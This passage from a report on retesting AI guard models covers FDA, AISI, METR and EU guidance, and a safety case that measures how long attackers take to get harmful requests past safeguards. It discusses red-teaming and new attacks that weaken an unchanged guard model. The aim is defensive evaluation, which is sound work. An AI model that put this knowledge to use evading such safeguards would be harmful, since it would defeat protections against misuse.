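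In the third week, the developer fine-tunes the model again, using only harmless examples, to stop false alarms on medical questions. The false positive rate on these questions falls from 6% to 2%. But the suite also contains 200 harmful prompts in Swahili, a language the developer has deliberately kept out of training. On these, 14 verdicts change from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

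The schedule requires a full OOD round after this result, because a patch for medical questions in English has made the model worse in an area the patch wasn't meant to change. The developer can avoid the 400 hours by not releasing the patch. A new base model is due the following week, so it makes more sense to add the medical questions to that model's training data, along with harmful examples in several languages other than Swahili. Medical users will keep getting false alarms for a little longer.

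The new base model arrives in the fourth week. The old test inputs are still useful, but none of the old results apply to the new model. The developer chooses a new threshold and runs the whole suite, then opens a sealed test set and scores both versions on it. After that, the developer hires red-teamers for another 400 hours. The second week's version stays in service until the red-teamers finish.

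Four full rounds would have taken 1,600 hours of red-teaming. The schedule required only one, partly because of the order of the changes. A full round in the third week would have tested a version that was about to be replaced. Large changes are best made just before a full round, although an urgent patch can't wait for one.

Small fine-tunes also add up, so after the base-model swap the developer should compare each later candidate with both its predecessor and the version that people red-teamed. If the share of verdicts on harmful inputs that differ from the red-teamed version's exceeds a preset limit, such as 2%, the developer should run a new round of human red-teaming, even if every update passed on its own.

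### What existing rules require

No regulator or institute discussed here sets a retesting schedule for guard models, but some have dealt with the same problem in related fields. The closest parallel comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. A manufacturer normally has to submit a significantly changed device for review again. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer of a device that uses AI can instead have a plan for future changes reviewed along with the device. The plan has three parts:

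- **Description of modifications:** each planned change and the performance that the changed device must reach.
- **Modification protocol:** the methods for developing, testing and introducing each change.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and how the protocol reduces the risks.

In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on an earlier edition, officials explained that a change needs no new submission if the plan lists it and the manufacturer follows the agreed methods and meets the agreed performance. If any of these conditions isn't met, the manufacturer has to work out whether the ordinary rules require a submission. The plan is optional, and it covers only the version of the device that FDA authorised it with.

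A guard model developer could write a similar plan for fine-tunes that use at most 1,000 new examples and keep the same base model and policy. The protocol would set out the tests and limits, much as SESG's release gate does. An update that failed any limit would fall outside the plan and need a full OOD round. The assessment of combined effects would address the build-up of small changes.

The FDA rules also guard against gradual decline. A manufacturer that seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one must use the version of the existing device that FDA originally cleared, before any changes under its plan.

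The FDA rules are only an analogy for guard models, unless the guard model is part of a medical device. Some users also try to get past guard models, whereas patients don't alter their scans to defeat a diagnostic classifier, so a plan for a guard model would need an expiry date or regular red-teaming.

Advice from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, applies more directly to guard models because it concerns safeguards against misuse. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps, and the fourth is a plan for regular reassessment. AISI's reason is that safeguards strong enough at release can become too weak as people develop new attacks. The advice is voluntary, and AISI's summary of it doesn't say how often to reassess.

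AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists events that should prompt new tests of an AI system. They include major model updates, new tools such as web search, fine-tuning for a special field and longer input limits, as well as outside discoveries of ways round the safeguards. AISI describes its own testing in three tiers:

| Tier | Methods | Time for the tests |
|---|---|---|
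| Light | Automated tests | A few days |
| Standard | Some manual work and expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, and sometimes studies of human users | Several weeks |

A worrying or surprising result in one tier leads to testing in the next. The retesting schedule above works the same way, so its lighter tests may also miss something that the heavier ones would find. AISI says it is an open question how often this happens. Developers could better estimate it by occasionally running the full tests on updates that passed the light ones.

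*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is a template for AI companies' safety policies, published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It calls for a partial or complete reassessment after four kinds of event: a material change in how other systems use the model, an unforeseen pattern of use, a change of system architecture that could affect the model's behaviour, and a change in the running environment that could affect safety measures. The last could include an update to a guard model.

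The template also lets a company skip some or all of the assessment for a slightly modified model if the reasons for accepting the original's risk "clearly apply" to the new one. The company therefore has to examine those reasons as well as the size of the modification. If one reason was that red-teamers found no way past the guard model, even a small fine-tune of the guard model weakens it. The template is not binding, and METR says the template does not represent its view of an ideal policy.

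METR based the template mainly on a draft of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose final version appeared in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code agree to update a model's safety report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's case for accepting the risk. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Signing is voluntary, but the Code helps companies comply with the EU AI Act, which is law.

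The Code's safety chapter covers only the most capable general-purpose models, so it does not cover a small guard model directly. The guard model matters under the chapter because it is one of the protections that the protected model's safety report relies on. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, explains that safety filters belong to the system a company builds around a model, and that the AI Act regulates models and systems through different mechanisms. A guard model update could therefore oblige a company to reassess the protected model, even though the Code sets no tests for the guard model itself.

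### When attackers change and the guard model does not

A guard model can need retesting even when it hasn't been updated, because attackers keep finding new methods. Rerunning a fixed test suite won't show whether those methods work, since an unchanged model gives the same results on the same inputs. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could plan for new attacks. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper's example covers a fictional company whose assistant could help amateurs cause large-scale harm if its safeguards failed.

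The company's red team goes on attacking the system for as long as it is in service, and also looks for new methods on social media and black markets. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the work, mentions paying outsiders for the weaknesses they find as another source of continuous evidence. The main measurement is how long it takes to get a given number of harmful requests past the safeguards. The safety case turns that time into an estimate of risk with the formula

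p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

where r is the number of requests, Q is the number that a person would make per day with an unprotected assistant, E(r) is the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards, and p is the probability of succeeding at the harmful project after a given time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone needs 100 requests and makes 10 a day. With an unprotected assistant, this takes 10 days. If the safeguards add 20 days of work, the person needs 30 days to have the same chance of success, and many people will give up before then. If a new attack cuts the extra work to 2 days, the person needs only 12 days. The guard model then provides much less protection, even though it hasn't changed.

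The company commits to correcting the problem within a month of seeing the estimated risk approach its limit, by improving the safeguards or restricting access to the assistant. To test whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated an attack that suddenly appears and defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because the harmful projects take a long time. They stress that the settings are highly uncertain and that the one-month period is an arbitrary placeholder.

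The imaginary company also retrains its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered attacks, so red-teamers never face one fixed version for long. The safety case therefore covers the whole process, including the daily patches, rather than one version. During red-teaming, the company patches the system after every three successful requests as well as every 24 hours. Its experts judge that amateurs would gain nothing from more than three successes a day, so the extra patches should not make the system look safer than it is.

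This is a practical way to handle frequent updates, but it works only if the red team would notice when a patch does harm. Red teamers who are rewarded for new successes may see little point in retrying attacks that failed last month, yet a faulty patch could make those attacks work again. Automatically rerunning recorded attacks after each patch would test for this with little effort.

The approach also depends on serious harm taking time. If an attacker could cause it within a few days, or with a handful of requests, a company could not count on finding the new attack and repairing the guard model in time. Clymer and colleagues leave that case as an open problem.
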